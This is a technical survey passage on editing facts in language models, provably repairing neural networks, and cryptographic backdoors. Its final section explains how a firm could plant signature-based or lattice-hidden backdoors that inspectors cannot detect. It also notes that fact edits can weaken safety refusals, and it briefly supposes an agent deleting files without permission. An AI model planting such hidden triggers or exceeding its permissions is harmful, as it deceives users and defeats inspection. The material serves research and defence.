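As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME treats the new fact as a strict requirement, while MEMIT only minimizes the combined error on old and new facts. If C is the identity in the two-dimensional example, MEMIT would move the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). MEMIT has a setting that controls how much the old facts count. It also edits several layers in turn (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights), and each edit closes part of the remaining gap.

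After MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their paraphrases correctly. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, the model answered 21.0% of the edited questions correctly and 0.9% of those about unrelated facts.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the strict requirement on the old facts instead. Let K₀ hold the keys of the facts to preserve. If a change Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the edited matrix gives the same outputs for those keys. AlphaEdit meets this condition by multiplying each change by a matrix P that removes every direction spanned by the preserved keys. It fits the new facts by least squares within the remaining directions, with a penalty on large changes.

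Suppose the edit in the two-dimensional example must preserve (0.6, 0.8). The only free direction is then (0.8, −0.6). A change along it can still send (1, 0) to (0, 1), but it also moves (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25). Preserving (0, 1) as well would leave no free direction, so no edit would be possible.

Language models also have little room for edits. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than a key has dimensions, and hardly any direction is entirely unused. They therefore treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the preserved keys use it, is at most 0.01, although the proof requires it to be exactly zero. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that the estimated free directions let part of each edit leak into preserved facts, and that this leakage accumulates over successive edits.

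| Method | At the new keys | At the old keys |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Exact, for one key | Smallest total error |
| MEMIT | Smallest total error | Smallest total error |
| AlphaEdit | Smallest error in the free directions | Exact for the sampled keys, if the free directions are entirely unused |

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of them, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the model's score for similar subjects fell from 89.5% before the edits to 67.9% afterward, so AlphaEdit didn't protect many of the facts closest to the edits, despite the proof about preserved keys.

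### Letting the edited model answer freely

These scores come from tests that are easier than normal use. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" when someone asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married. Many tests use teacher forcing, which supplies "Horacio" before checking the next word, even if the model started with another name. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides any errors the model would have added.

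Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed this help. They collected 19,249 ordinary questions, edited each model on the questions it had got wrong, let the models answer freely, and had a language model judge the answers. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Scores also fell steeply on the older benchmarks, so harder questions explain only a small part of the drop.

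| Llama 3 8B, one edit at a time | Usual test | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% |

The low average is partly due to WISE and GRACE, which add new components instead of changing existing weights. Models edited with them often gave the right answer and then continued with something false. ROME and MEMIT did much better but still failed on about a third of the questions. After 1,000 edits to the same model, the average across methods fell to about 10%. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise finds that edits that look good under teacher forcing often fail in free generation after large changes to the weights.

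### Facts that should change along with the edit

Someone who learns that the Space Needle has moved to Paris also knows that it is now in France. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether an edited model's answers reflect such implications. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes the benchmark's criteria, which cover both facts that should change and facts that shouldn't. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 single edits about well-known subjects, including those for its own method, also called SUIT.

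| Type of question | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow logically from the edit | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Two-step questions that continue from the new answer | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Two-step questions that start from another subject | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same fact under another name for the subject | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Other facts about the subject, which shouldn't change | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

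MEMIT's 13.1% for other names is far below its results for single edits elsewhere, so its column may reflect poor settings. The remaining two methods handled other names perfectly but got only about a quarter of the logical consequences right. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls these consequences the hardest category, although every method failed one kind of two-step question in this test.

Even the modest scores may be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) found that the answers to 31.9% of the test questions about consequences appear word for word in the edit, so a model can answer those questions correctly by copying.

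### Thousands of edits in a row

Each edit can damage earlier ones. In the two-dimensional example, the first edit changed the output for (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). Suppose a second ROME edit, again with C as the identity, restores that output to (0.6, 0.8). The output for (1, 0) then becomes (0.36, 0.64) instead of (0, 1), which undoes about a third of the first edit. Solving for both keys at once would have given both intended outputs.

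*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes this damage in GPT-J. As edits were added one at a time, the model got steadily worse at recalling facts about similar subjects. It also forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

AlphaEdit postpones the problem. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed its main scores after 2,000 edits. They found that it stayed stable up to 3,000 edits, the most that Fang and colleagues had tried, but that performance declined after about 5,000. Its advantage also carried over unevenly to newer model families such as Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) followed AlphaEdit through 10,000 edits to Llama 3. By the end, the directions in which the edited matrix acts most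 strongly had rotated far from the original ones, and the model's general language abilities had collapsed.

Suresh and Hariharan also tested edited models on XSTest, a benchmark of safety-related refusals, and found that large numbers of edits made refusal behavior worse. The edits changed only facts, so someone updating a model this way could unintentionally weaken its safety training.

One explanation for the decline is that a model barely uses some directions of its internal vectors. According to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), even a small edit can be much larger than the normal signal in those directions, and repeated edits also shift the directions themselves.

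Several 2026 methods withstand many more edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compares three approaches over 10,000 edits. Methods that ignore earlier edits damaged the model within a few hundred edits, and the upper bound on their weight drift grows in proportion to the number of edits. For methods that penalize interference with earlier edits, the bound grows only logarithmically, but they could still fail after thousands of edits. Methods designed to match the result of making all the edits in one batch kept the model's language abilities and the size of its weights fairly stable throughout.

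*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) applied 19,086 and 20,877 edits one at a time, and only its own method, which controls the size of the vectors involved, showed no clear decline. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that with a particular normalization step, early edits can make later ones safer, because successive changes become nearly perpendicular to each other. Long sequences of edits therefore don't have to ruin a model, but limiting how far the weights drift doesn't guarantee that any particular fact survives.

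### Layers built to store facts

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) also build a fact store from scratch in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, calculating the weights of an entire MLP layer from a list of facts. Each fact pairs a key vector with a value vector. The layer stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the correct value vector than with any other value vector.

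In the simplest construction, every key has a 1 in one position, a −1 in another and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the layer should return 5 for the key (1, −1, 0). A ReLU turns the key into (1, 0, 0). In parallel, multiplying the key by a matrix whose first row is (0, −5, 0) gives a vector whose first entry is 5. Multiplying the two results entry by entry keeps the 5 and sets the other entries to zero. Each key's number is stored in a different entry of the matrix, so the stored numbers don't interfere. For more general keys, the method sets one matrix at random and solves linear equations for another.

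Dugan and colleagues save space by storing a short code for each value instead of a complete value vector for each fact. This is enough because the layer only has to identify the right value. A random matrix expands the code into a full vector, and the code's length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of values.

This makes the layer nearly as small as possible. Choosing among 1,000 answers takes about 10 bits, so 1,000 such facts take about 10,000 bits. In general, if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, storing F facts with F possible answers takes at least on the order of F log F weights. Dugan and colleagues prove that their layer needs at most a constant multiple of F log F weights if the value vectors are well separated. But the multiple is large, and layers trained by gradient descent stored the same facts with about one-twentieth as many weights.

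A fact that the layer stores is not always one that a transformer can use. Attention mixes other tokens into the key, so the correct value has to win by some margin. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, prove that for evenly spread keys and values, a simpler construction has a margin of at least

1 − c√(F log F / (md)),

where m is the number of neurons, d is the number of entries in each vector, and c is a constant. The subtracted term measures interference from the other facts, which is the same problem as ROME's spillover. A sufficient margin protects each fact in a small region around its key, and not only at the key itself.

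To change facts, both teams replace the whole layer with one that stores the revised list. Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the facts in a one-layer transformer trained on sentences about books and authors. Replacing the layer scored 0.999 on a combined measure of edited facts, paraphrases and unedited facts, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit. That replacement layer was trained, but layers with calculated weights also scored above 0.98 in a separate test. The comparison favors replacement because the transformer had learned from the start to use a separate layer for storing facts, which an ordinary language model doesn't have.

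Facts interfere less when their keys hardly overlap. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote science facts into a sparse table with one fact per row. Deleting one written line changed only about one of the answers to 3,530 test questions. Edits stayed local less reliably when Claude wrote facts into a transformer. But the best written table answered only 54.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.1% for a small pretrained language model fine-tuned on the same kind of question.

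### From facts to conduct

Editing how a model behaves would be more useful for AI safety than editing what it knows. Yang and colleagues mention earlier work that used editing to reduce bias, protect privacy or insert harmful content. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other methods to moral judgments, mainly in GPT-2 XL, with a smaller experiment on Llama 2 7B.

ROME normally takes its key from the name of a subject, but a moral judgment often has no such name. *CounterMoral* therefore uses the last token of the phrase that describes the action, which ties the edit to a particular description. Someone who wants a model to condemn deception would need the edit to work for both "hid the test results" and "let the customer believe it was new", whose keys may have little in common. As in the two-dimensional example, how much of the correction each phrase receives depends on how much its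 key overlaps with the edited key.

The same difficulty applies to toxic language and to the actions of AI agents. An agent that deletes files without permission may do so after any of thousands of instructions, and no single key covers them all. Astra's loop repair did change a general habit, because looping text shared a direction that Astra could find. A model could also learn to call an action wrong and still carry it out, so testing its stated judgments wouldn't show how it behaves as an agent.

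Even for facts, ROME's guarantee is narrow. The formula ensures that one matrix returns v for one key, but that key is an average over random openings, and an actual prompt may not produce it exactly. The later layers determine whether v leads to the new answer, which only tests can show. A belief would also have to hold in both directions and carry through to its consequences, and edited models often fail at this. A rule of conduct has to hold in situations nobody has listed, so proving that it does would require an edit whose guarantee covers whole regions of inputs.

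## Repairing a network so that a property provably holds

The goal of provable repair is to find the smallest change to a trained network's weights that makes it satisfy a specification it currently violates, at every point in a region of inputs. ROME doesn't provide this kind of guarantee. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) introduced the problem and an efficient way to solve it.

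The user supplies a region P of inputs and a set Q of acceptable outputs. Both are polytopes, meaning shapes with flat sides, such as intervals, triangles and boxes. Given a network N with weights θ, the task is to find new weights θ′ that minimize ‖θ′ − θ‖ while ensuring that N(x; θ′) is in Q for every x in P.

### A network with one weight

Suppose the network f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) must output at most 5 for every x from 1 to 3. It breaks this rule whenever x is above 2.5, and f(3) is 6. The interval contains infinitely many points, so nobody can test them all. But ReLU(x) equals x throughout the interval, so the graph of f is a straight line there. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so checking f(1) and f(3) is enough to tell whether the rule holds on the whole interval.

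If the weight changes from 2 to 2 + Δ, the two ends require:

- at x = 1: 2 + Δ ≤ 5, so Δ ≤ 3
- at x = 3: 3(2 + Δ) ≤ 5, so Δ ≤ −1/3

The smallest change that meets both conditions is −1/3, which makes the weight 5/3. The repair also lowers outputs that were already acceptable, such as f(2), which falls from 4 to 3.33. The proof doesn't cover x = 4, where the repaired network outputs 6.67.

Larger ReLU networks are also piecewise linear. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so it is linear. The points where units switch divide the input space into polytopes, one for each pattern of on and off units.

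Every point in a piece is a weighted average of the piece's corners, and the network's output at that point is the same weighted average of its outputs at the corners. If the outputs at all the corners satisfy a linear inequality, so does the output at every point in the piece.

Repairing only the ends of an input range works only when the range lies within one linear piece of the network. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for x from 1.5 to 3. After a repair that considers only the two ends, the outputs there are 0.35 and 0.4. But a unit switches on at x = 2, where the output is 0.532, which is above the limit.

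### Turning repair into a linear program

Changing a weight can also move the borders between pieces. For example, the unit ReLU(x − 1) switches on at x = 1. Raising its input weight from 1 to 2 doubles its slope but also moves the switching point to x = 0.5. Because of such effects, repairing even a single layer is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using two copies of the network, together called a decoupled network. One copy keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The other uses that on/off pattern to compute the output, and the repair changes only this second copy. In the example, the unit still switches on at 1, but from there it outputs 2x − 1.

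With the switches fixed, the output depends linearly on the changes to any one layer of the second copy. If Δ is the list of changes, then

N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ,

where Jₓ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to that layer's weights. Derivatives normally give only an approximation for small changes, but this equation is exact for changes of any size. A requirement such as a·N′(x) ≤ b therefore becomes a linear inequality in Δ.

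The method minimizes the total or the largest change, subject to these inequalities at every corner of every piece in the region. This is a linear program, like the one Barry used to choose an edit for Qwen. The solver either finds the smallest repair or proves that no change to the chosen layer will work. Gradient descent can't prove this, because a failed attempt might have succeeded with other settings.

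A decoupled network's output can jump at a border, as when the unit above goes from 0 to 1 at x = 1, so the method has to check each border corner once for every piece that touches it. A simple implementation also stores twice as many weights. Repairing the last layer avoids both problems if no ReLU follows it, because the change then can't affect any switch and the repaired network is an ordinary one.

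### Repairing a collision-avoidance network

The most studied test case is ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft. One of these networks, N2,9, has seven layers and 13,350 weights. It takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft and outputs one of five advisories. Earlier verification work showed that it violates property 8, which allows only two of the advisories in a certain part of the input space.

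Sotoudeh and Thakur had to adapt property 8. Their software could find the pieces of such a network only in two dimensions, so they chose ten random two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional region, each containing violations. A linear program can't express "either of these two advisories", so at each corner they required whichever of the two the original network had ranked higher. This requirement is stricter than property 8, so meeting it on a slice guarantees property 8 there.

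They compared the repair with ordinary fine-tuning on points sampled from the same slices.

| | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Result on the ten slices | Proved correct at every point | 181 errors on sampled points, up from 3 |
| Other violations that remained, out of 5,466 | 290 | 216 |
| Correct points that became wrong, out of 5,466 | 0 | 650 |
| Time | 21 seconds | Stopped after 78 minutes |

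The repair changed only the last layer, because the solver proved that no other single layer had a solution. It fixed most violations outside the slices too, but 290 remained, so the network still violated property 8.

### Moving the pieces instead of counting them

Tao and colleagues repaired the same network over all five dimensions with a tool called APRNN, which keeps the network's original layout. APRNN changes the weights so that a whole region lies in one piece. It then needs to check only the region's corners and doesn't have to list the pieces in the region.

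To do this, APRNN chooses an on/off pattern and requires every unit to follow it at every corner of the region. In the small example above, the unit ReLU(x − 2) violates this requirement because it switches on at x = 2, inside the interval from 1.5 to 3. APRNN changes it to ReLU(0.75x − 2.25), which switches on at x = 3. The interval then lies in a single linear piece, and a second step brings the outputs at its ends within the limits.

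These requirements stay linear if each step changes the weights of only one layer, along with the biases of that layer and later ones. APRNN can repeat the step for other layers. However, holding the pattern fixed rules out some repairs, so APRNN can fail even when a repair exists.

For N2,9, Tao and colleagues divided the inputs covered by five safety properties into 27,600 simplices, the five-dimensional equivalent of triangles. APRNN took 102 seconds to return a network that provably satisfies all five properties on every input they cover. The network could still give poor advice on other inputs.

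Repairing a network on only part of its input space can create violations elsewhere. Tao and colleagues repaired a network on 24 small boxes of inputs that contained violations. The repair also fixed all 169,625 violations they tested outside those boxes, but it created new violations at 0.60% of about 284 million points where the original network had satisfied the properties.

The number of corners limits this approach. A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, so ACAS Xu, with five inputs, has only 32 per box. When Tao and colleagues let 16 pixels of a digit image vary, the box had 65,536 corners and the repair took 3.7 hours. Letting all 784 pixels vary would give 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. APRNN also repaired VGG19, an image classifier with 143.7 million weights, but only for 50 individual images, not for any region around them.

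### Bounds instead of corners

Tao and Thakur's *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024) avoids corners by calculating limits on the output. In the one-weight example, the output is wx for x from 1 to 3, so it can't exceed the larger of w and 3w. Their tool, PREPARED, introduces an upper bound v and requires v ≥ w, v ≥ 3w and v ≤ 5. The largest w that meets these conditions is again 5/3.

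With many inputs, PREPARED bounds each product of a weight and an input separately and adds up the bounds, so the number of inequalities grows with the number of weights rather than the number of corners. It then passes the bounds through each later layer in turn, changing only the biases in those layers so that the problem stays linear.

Bounding each unit separately can overestimate how much the output varies. For example, if two units both output x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But when x ranges from 1 to 3, separate bounds allow any result from −2 to 2. The guarantee is still correct, but PREPARED may change the weights more than necessary or miss a repair that exists.

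Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on problems from a 2022 competition for network verification tools. It fixed all 423 cases in which a network violated a single property, each within 45 seconds. The better of two other methods, which alternated between fine-tuning and verification, fixed 185. When a network had to satisfy all its properties at once, PREPARED succeeded in 62 of 66 cases. The competition doesn't supply the data needed to measure accuracy, so these results don't show how the repairs affected the networks' normal performance.

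PREPARED repaired an image classifier with 51.9 million weights so that it provably classified 50 foggy images correctly, even if every pixel value changed by up to 1/255 of its range. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell only from 28.85% to 28.16%, but the share of test images for which a verifier could prove this kind of robustness fell from 20.46% to 16.80%.

None of these methods finds the smallest repair across all of a network's weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies a version of this problem, whether changing at most k weights can make a specification hold for every input. This combines a search over weight changes with a check over all inputs, and the paper conjectures that it is harder than the NP-complete problems.

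The paper also points out that repair tools search over continuous values and then round the result. Rounding can undo a minimal repair, which usually only just satisfies the specification. In the one-weight example, rounding 5/3 to 1.67 gives an output of 5.01 at x = 3. A user can prevent this by requiring a small safety margin or by verifying the rounded network.

### Repairs to language models

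Researchers have also applied provable repair to language models, but mostly with guarantees that cover only listed examples. In an early case that comes closer to a regional guarantee, Tao and Thakur (2024) edited BERT, a 12-layer transformer, to classify the sentiment of 66 sentences correctly even when each number representing a sentence changes by up to 0.0001. A verifier could confirm this for 60 of the sentences before the edit and for all 66 afterward, while overall accuracy fell from 84.07% to 83.52%. Because the changes are so small, the guarantee doesn't cover rewording a sentence.

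*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) describes edits to Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B that bring a measure of how much each token contributes to the model's answer close to that of a larger model. The tool met this constraint for all 200 chosen sentences in about 10 minutes for Llama and 32 minutes for Qwen. Llama's accuracy on other sentences fell from 60.6% to 59.6% after the edit. So a model can closely match a better model's token contributions on the chosen sentences without becoming better at the task.

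*WARP* (2026) repairs an inner layer of a language transformer by solving a quadratic program, which is like a linear program but minimizes a quadratic function. It guarantees a correct answer, with a margin, for every example in the repair set. If the constraints are too hard to satisfy, WARP briefly fine-tunes the layer first. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, provides a similar guarantee for a given list of images.

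*FORGE* (2026) applies repair to models that generate text. It edits only the final matrix, which turns the residual stream vector h into a score for each possible next token. If that matrix has a row w for each token, the token's score is w·h. To make the model prefer a harmless token over a toxic one by a margin m, FORGE requires

(w_harmless − w_toxic)·h ≥ m.

This is linear in the weights and exact for the given h. Other constraints protect the model's top choice at selected positions elsewhere.

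Changing a token also changes the text that follows, so a correct choice at one position doesn't ensure that the whole sentence is acceptable. FORGE therefore also generates the full sentence and accepts an edit only if a toxicity classifier scores the sentence below a threshold. This guarantee covers the prompts in the repair set when the model always picks its highest-scoring token, and it depends on the classifier's accuracy. Rewording a prompt produces a different h, to which neither guarantee applies.

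The largest networks have the narrowest guarantees.

| Work | Network | Weights | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | ACAS Xu N2,9 | 13,350 | Five properties, wherever they apply |
| Tao and Thakur, 2024 | Image classifier | 51.9 million | A tiny box around each of 50 images |
| Tao and colleagues | VGG19 | 143.7 million | 50 individual images |
| Tao and Thakur, 2025 | Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | Token contributions in 200 sentences |

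Other recent work still repairs networks over whole regions of inputs. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) changes a classifier's final layer so that all inputs similar to a listed one get the same answer. It first computes bounds on the network's internal features over all those inputs.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) repairs a system's barrier certificate and leaves the controller unchanged. A barrier certificate is a function whose values show that the system can't move from its starting states into an unsafe one. When a new unsafe area appears, such as an obstacle, the method adapts the last layer of an existing certificate to the region around that area.

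### What a repair does to other inputs

Minimizing the change to the weights is only a rough way to preserve a network's other behavior. Tao and colleagues compared several methods on a small digit classifier that misread most foggy images. Each method had to repair the classifier so that it read 100 of these images correctly.

| Method | Accuracy lost on clear digits | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits |
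|---|---|---|
| APRNN | 1.28 points | 31.53 points |
| Decoupled network | 2.13 points | 23.34 points |
| REASSURE | 0 | 0 |
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 |

REASSURE adds a small correcting network for each faulty piece instead of changing existing weights. *Neural network editing* (Fu, 2024) describes this approach as a way to remove a fault while changing the network's function only locally. In this test, neither REASSURE nor the lookup table, which stores the 100 correct answers, helped with any other foggy digits. The lookup table was ready in under a second, while REASSURE took eight minutes. In another test, correcting 500 pieces increased a network from 150,210 weights to 318 million. Tao and colleagues also found that REASSURE can return incorrect repairs when requirements conflict.

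Changing the existing weights is therefore worthwhile mainly when the fix should carry over to similar inputs, but a fix that carries over can also damage other behavior. Tao and colleagues repaired a small network that used GELU, a smooth activation function that many transformers use instead of ReLU. The repaired network classified all 100 of the foggy digits it was repaired on correctly, as guaranteed, but its accuracy on clear digits fell by 42 percentage points.

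### Output layers that enforce a constraint

Someone who only needs an output to stay at or below 5 can simply cap it. Adding the step y → y − ReLU(y − 5) leaves outputs up to 5 unchanged and turns anything larger into 5. For a network with several outputs and one constraint a·y ≤ b, the corresponding step is

y → y − a · ReLU(a·y − b) / ‖a‖².

It moves an output that breaks the constraint to the nearest output that satisfies it. For f(x) = 2 ReLU(x), the repaired weight and the cap give different results.

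| x | Original | Weight lowered to 5/3 | Output capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 (outside the region) | 8 | 6.67 | 5 |

The cap changes only the outputs that break the rule, and it works for every x, even if further training changes the weights before it.

*HardNet* (2024) uses this method to build networks that satisfy constraints on their inputs and outputs by design. It proves that these networks can approximate the same functions as unconstrained ones, as long as those functions satisfy the constraints. Its applications include control policies for safety-critical systems. Finding the nearest acceptable output quickly is harder for more general constraints, and *HardNet* leaves that problem to future work.

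An enforcing layer is simpler than repair when a short calculation can determine which outputs are acceptable for a given input, as is the case for many ACAS Xu rules. ACAS Xu picks the advisory with the lowest score, so a final layer could rule out an advisory in a box-shaped region of inputs by checking whether the five inputs are inside the box and, if so, raising that advisory's score. If the region has a more complicated shape, the check can require solving a linear program for each input, which Tao and colleagues found much slower than running a repaired network.

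Repair is more useful than a cap when the network has to keep its layout, or when the fix should extend to inputs that nobody listed. A cap also doesn't ensure that the network's answer is correct. At x = 3, the capped network returns 5 even if the correct value is 1.

### What the specification has to look like

Repair over regions needs a specification written as inequalities on inputs and outputs. Collision avoidance suits this because its inputs are a few measured quantities and its advisories depend on comparing scores. Even there, property 8 contains an "or", so Sotoudeh and Thakur had to prove a stricter property instead.

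Describing a region of images is harder. Tao and colleagues wanted a network to recognize five foggy 8s at any angle from −30° to 30°. They rotated each image to seven angles and used the polytope with those seven images as corners. APRNN's proof covers every point in that polytope, but the points inside it are blends of the seven images. A blend of an 8 at 0° and an 8 at 10° isn't an 8 at 5°, so the proof doesn't cover the rotations between the seven angles. When they tested real rotations at every whole degree, the repaired network got 99.3% right, up from 35.8%, but the remaining errors were on images that the specification was supposed to describe.

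Tao and Thakur acknowledge that formally defining safety for chatbots may be difficult or impossible, a problem that also affects other proposals for safe AI. They suggest replacing complex properties with simpler stand-ins or learning specifications from data. A proof would show that the network satisfies the stand-in, but people would still need other evidence that the stand-in captures what they want. Tao and Thakur also warn that someone could use provable editing to add a backdoor, since it works for any property the user chooses.

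## Backdoors that rest on a digital signature

A provable repair guarantees that a network has one stated property, but the bank in the loan example from Goldwasser and colleagues needs to know whether the outside firm has hidden any behavior in its classifier. Their proofs that the bank may be unable to find out assume, like most of modern cryptography, that certain mathematical problems take too long for any computer to solve.

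### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first, Backdoor, replaces honest training and returns a classifier and a secret key. The second, Activate, uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier puts it in the opposite class. The firm would run Backdoor once, before delivery, and then run Activate for each customer who pays to have a loan approved.

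They then define three properties that such a backdoor can have:

- It is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only query the classifier can tell whether it came from Backdoor or from honest training.
- It is white-box undetectable if the same is true of algorithms that receive the complete classifier, including every weight.
- It is non-replicable if seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key to make new ones.

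An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, such as the length of the key. Suppose an inspector's algorithm A outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. It fails to tell the two kinds of classifier apart if the difference

|Pr[A(backdoored) = 1] − Pr[A(honest) = 1]|

shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any other power of n as n grows.

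Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor must leave accuracy almost unchanged. The definition also compares the backdoored classifier with the output of one particular honest training method, so a proof of undetectability depends on which method is treated as honest.

### A secret checksum

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple version that uses no cryptography. The firm divides the numbers in an input into n groups and secretly picks "odd" or "even" for each group. The checksum holds if the count of non-negative numbers in every group matches that group's secret. When it holds, the sign of one chosen input number determines the altered network's answer. Otherwise, the altered network returns the same answer as the original.

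For example, suppose there are three groups of two numbers and the secret is odd, even, odd. The groups in the input (4, −1), (2, 5), (−3, −6) contain 1, 2 and 0 positive numbers, so only the last group fails. Changing −3 to 3 fixes it. With n groups, making the checksum hold takes at most n sign changes, and choosing the answer may take one more.

A tester who doesn't know the secret has an even chance of matching each group, so an input meets a 128-bit condition with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. If the tester tries 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) inputs, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁸, or about 3 in a billion billion billion. Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help, because until a test succeeds, every answer exactly matches the original network's.

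The checksum is still a poor backdoor because an inspector can read the secret from the weights, and anyone who knows the groups can work it out from a single altered input. The firm's first customer could then use the secret to compete with the firm.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature scheme solves the second problem. It uses a private key to sign messages and a public key to check signatures. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages of their choice. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

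The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. On a loan application, the signature could be in the last digits of the numbers, where changes attract little attention. If h is the original classifier and h̃ the altered one, then

- h̃(x) is the answer that the message in x asks for, if x contains a valid signature
- h̃(x) = h(x) otherwise.

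The network contains only the public key. The firm keeps the private key and uses it to sign applications for its customers.

Suppose an efficient algorithm without the private key finds an input x for which h̃(x) and h(x) differ. The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so the algorithm has forged one. If forgery is infeasible, finding such an input is infeasible too. A tester who never finds one sees only the original classifier's answers, which makes the backdoor black-box undetectable. This argument doesn't depend on how the firm trained h, so it applies to every classifier whose inputs have room for a signature.

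It also covers tests on ordinary loan applications. If these often contained valid signatures by accident, collecting applications would be an efficient way to forge signatures, which a secure signature scheme rules out. The difference in accuracy between the altered classifier and the original is therefore negligible.

The backdoor is non-replicable for a similar reason. Someone who has seen many altered applications has seen many valid signatures, but would still have to forge a signature to make a new one. They might instead find an ordinary adversarial example, a small change that fools the classifier without involving the signature check. The altered applications don't help with that either, because anyone could put their own public key into the network, sign as many applications as they like, and learn just as much from those.

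An inspector who reads the weights may notice the signature check, which honest training wouldn't produce, so this backdoor isn't white-box undetectable. However, the proof that triggering inputs are hard to find still holds, because it doesn't depend on the public key being secret. The inspector could therefore find the check and still be unable to produce any input that triggers the backdoor. By contrast, the inspector could read the trigger of the thirty-input unit described earlier directly from its weights.

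### Networks that look clean even from the inside

Goldwasser and colleagues study white-box undetectability in two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random weights. In both, the firm tampers only with the random numbers.

In the first kind, called random Fourier features, each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)). The weights g and the shift b are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the output layer. In the backdoored version, the weights look random but have a hidden relationship to a secret vector s: for every unit, g·s is extremely close to 1/2, 3/2 or another odd multiple of one half. Adding s to the input therefore moves each cosine by half a turn, and

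cos(2π(t + 1/2)) = −cos(2πt).

For example, a unit with t = 0.1 goes from 0.81 to −0.81. Every hidden unit changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. (The proof assumes that no input lies extremely close to the boundary between the classes.)

To detect this, an inspector would have to distinguish the weights from ordinary random numbers without knowing s. An efficient way to do so would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These problems include estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if at least one of these problems is hard even for quantum computers.

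The inspector could also have the training data and the random numbers and still not find the backdoor. A certificate that the firm ran the right program on the right data wouldn't expose it either, unless the certificate also covered where the random numbers came from.

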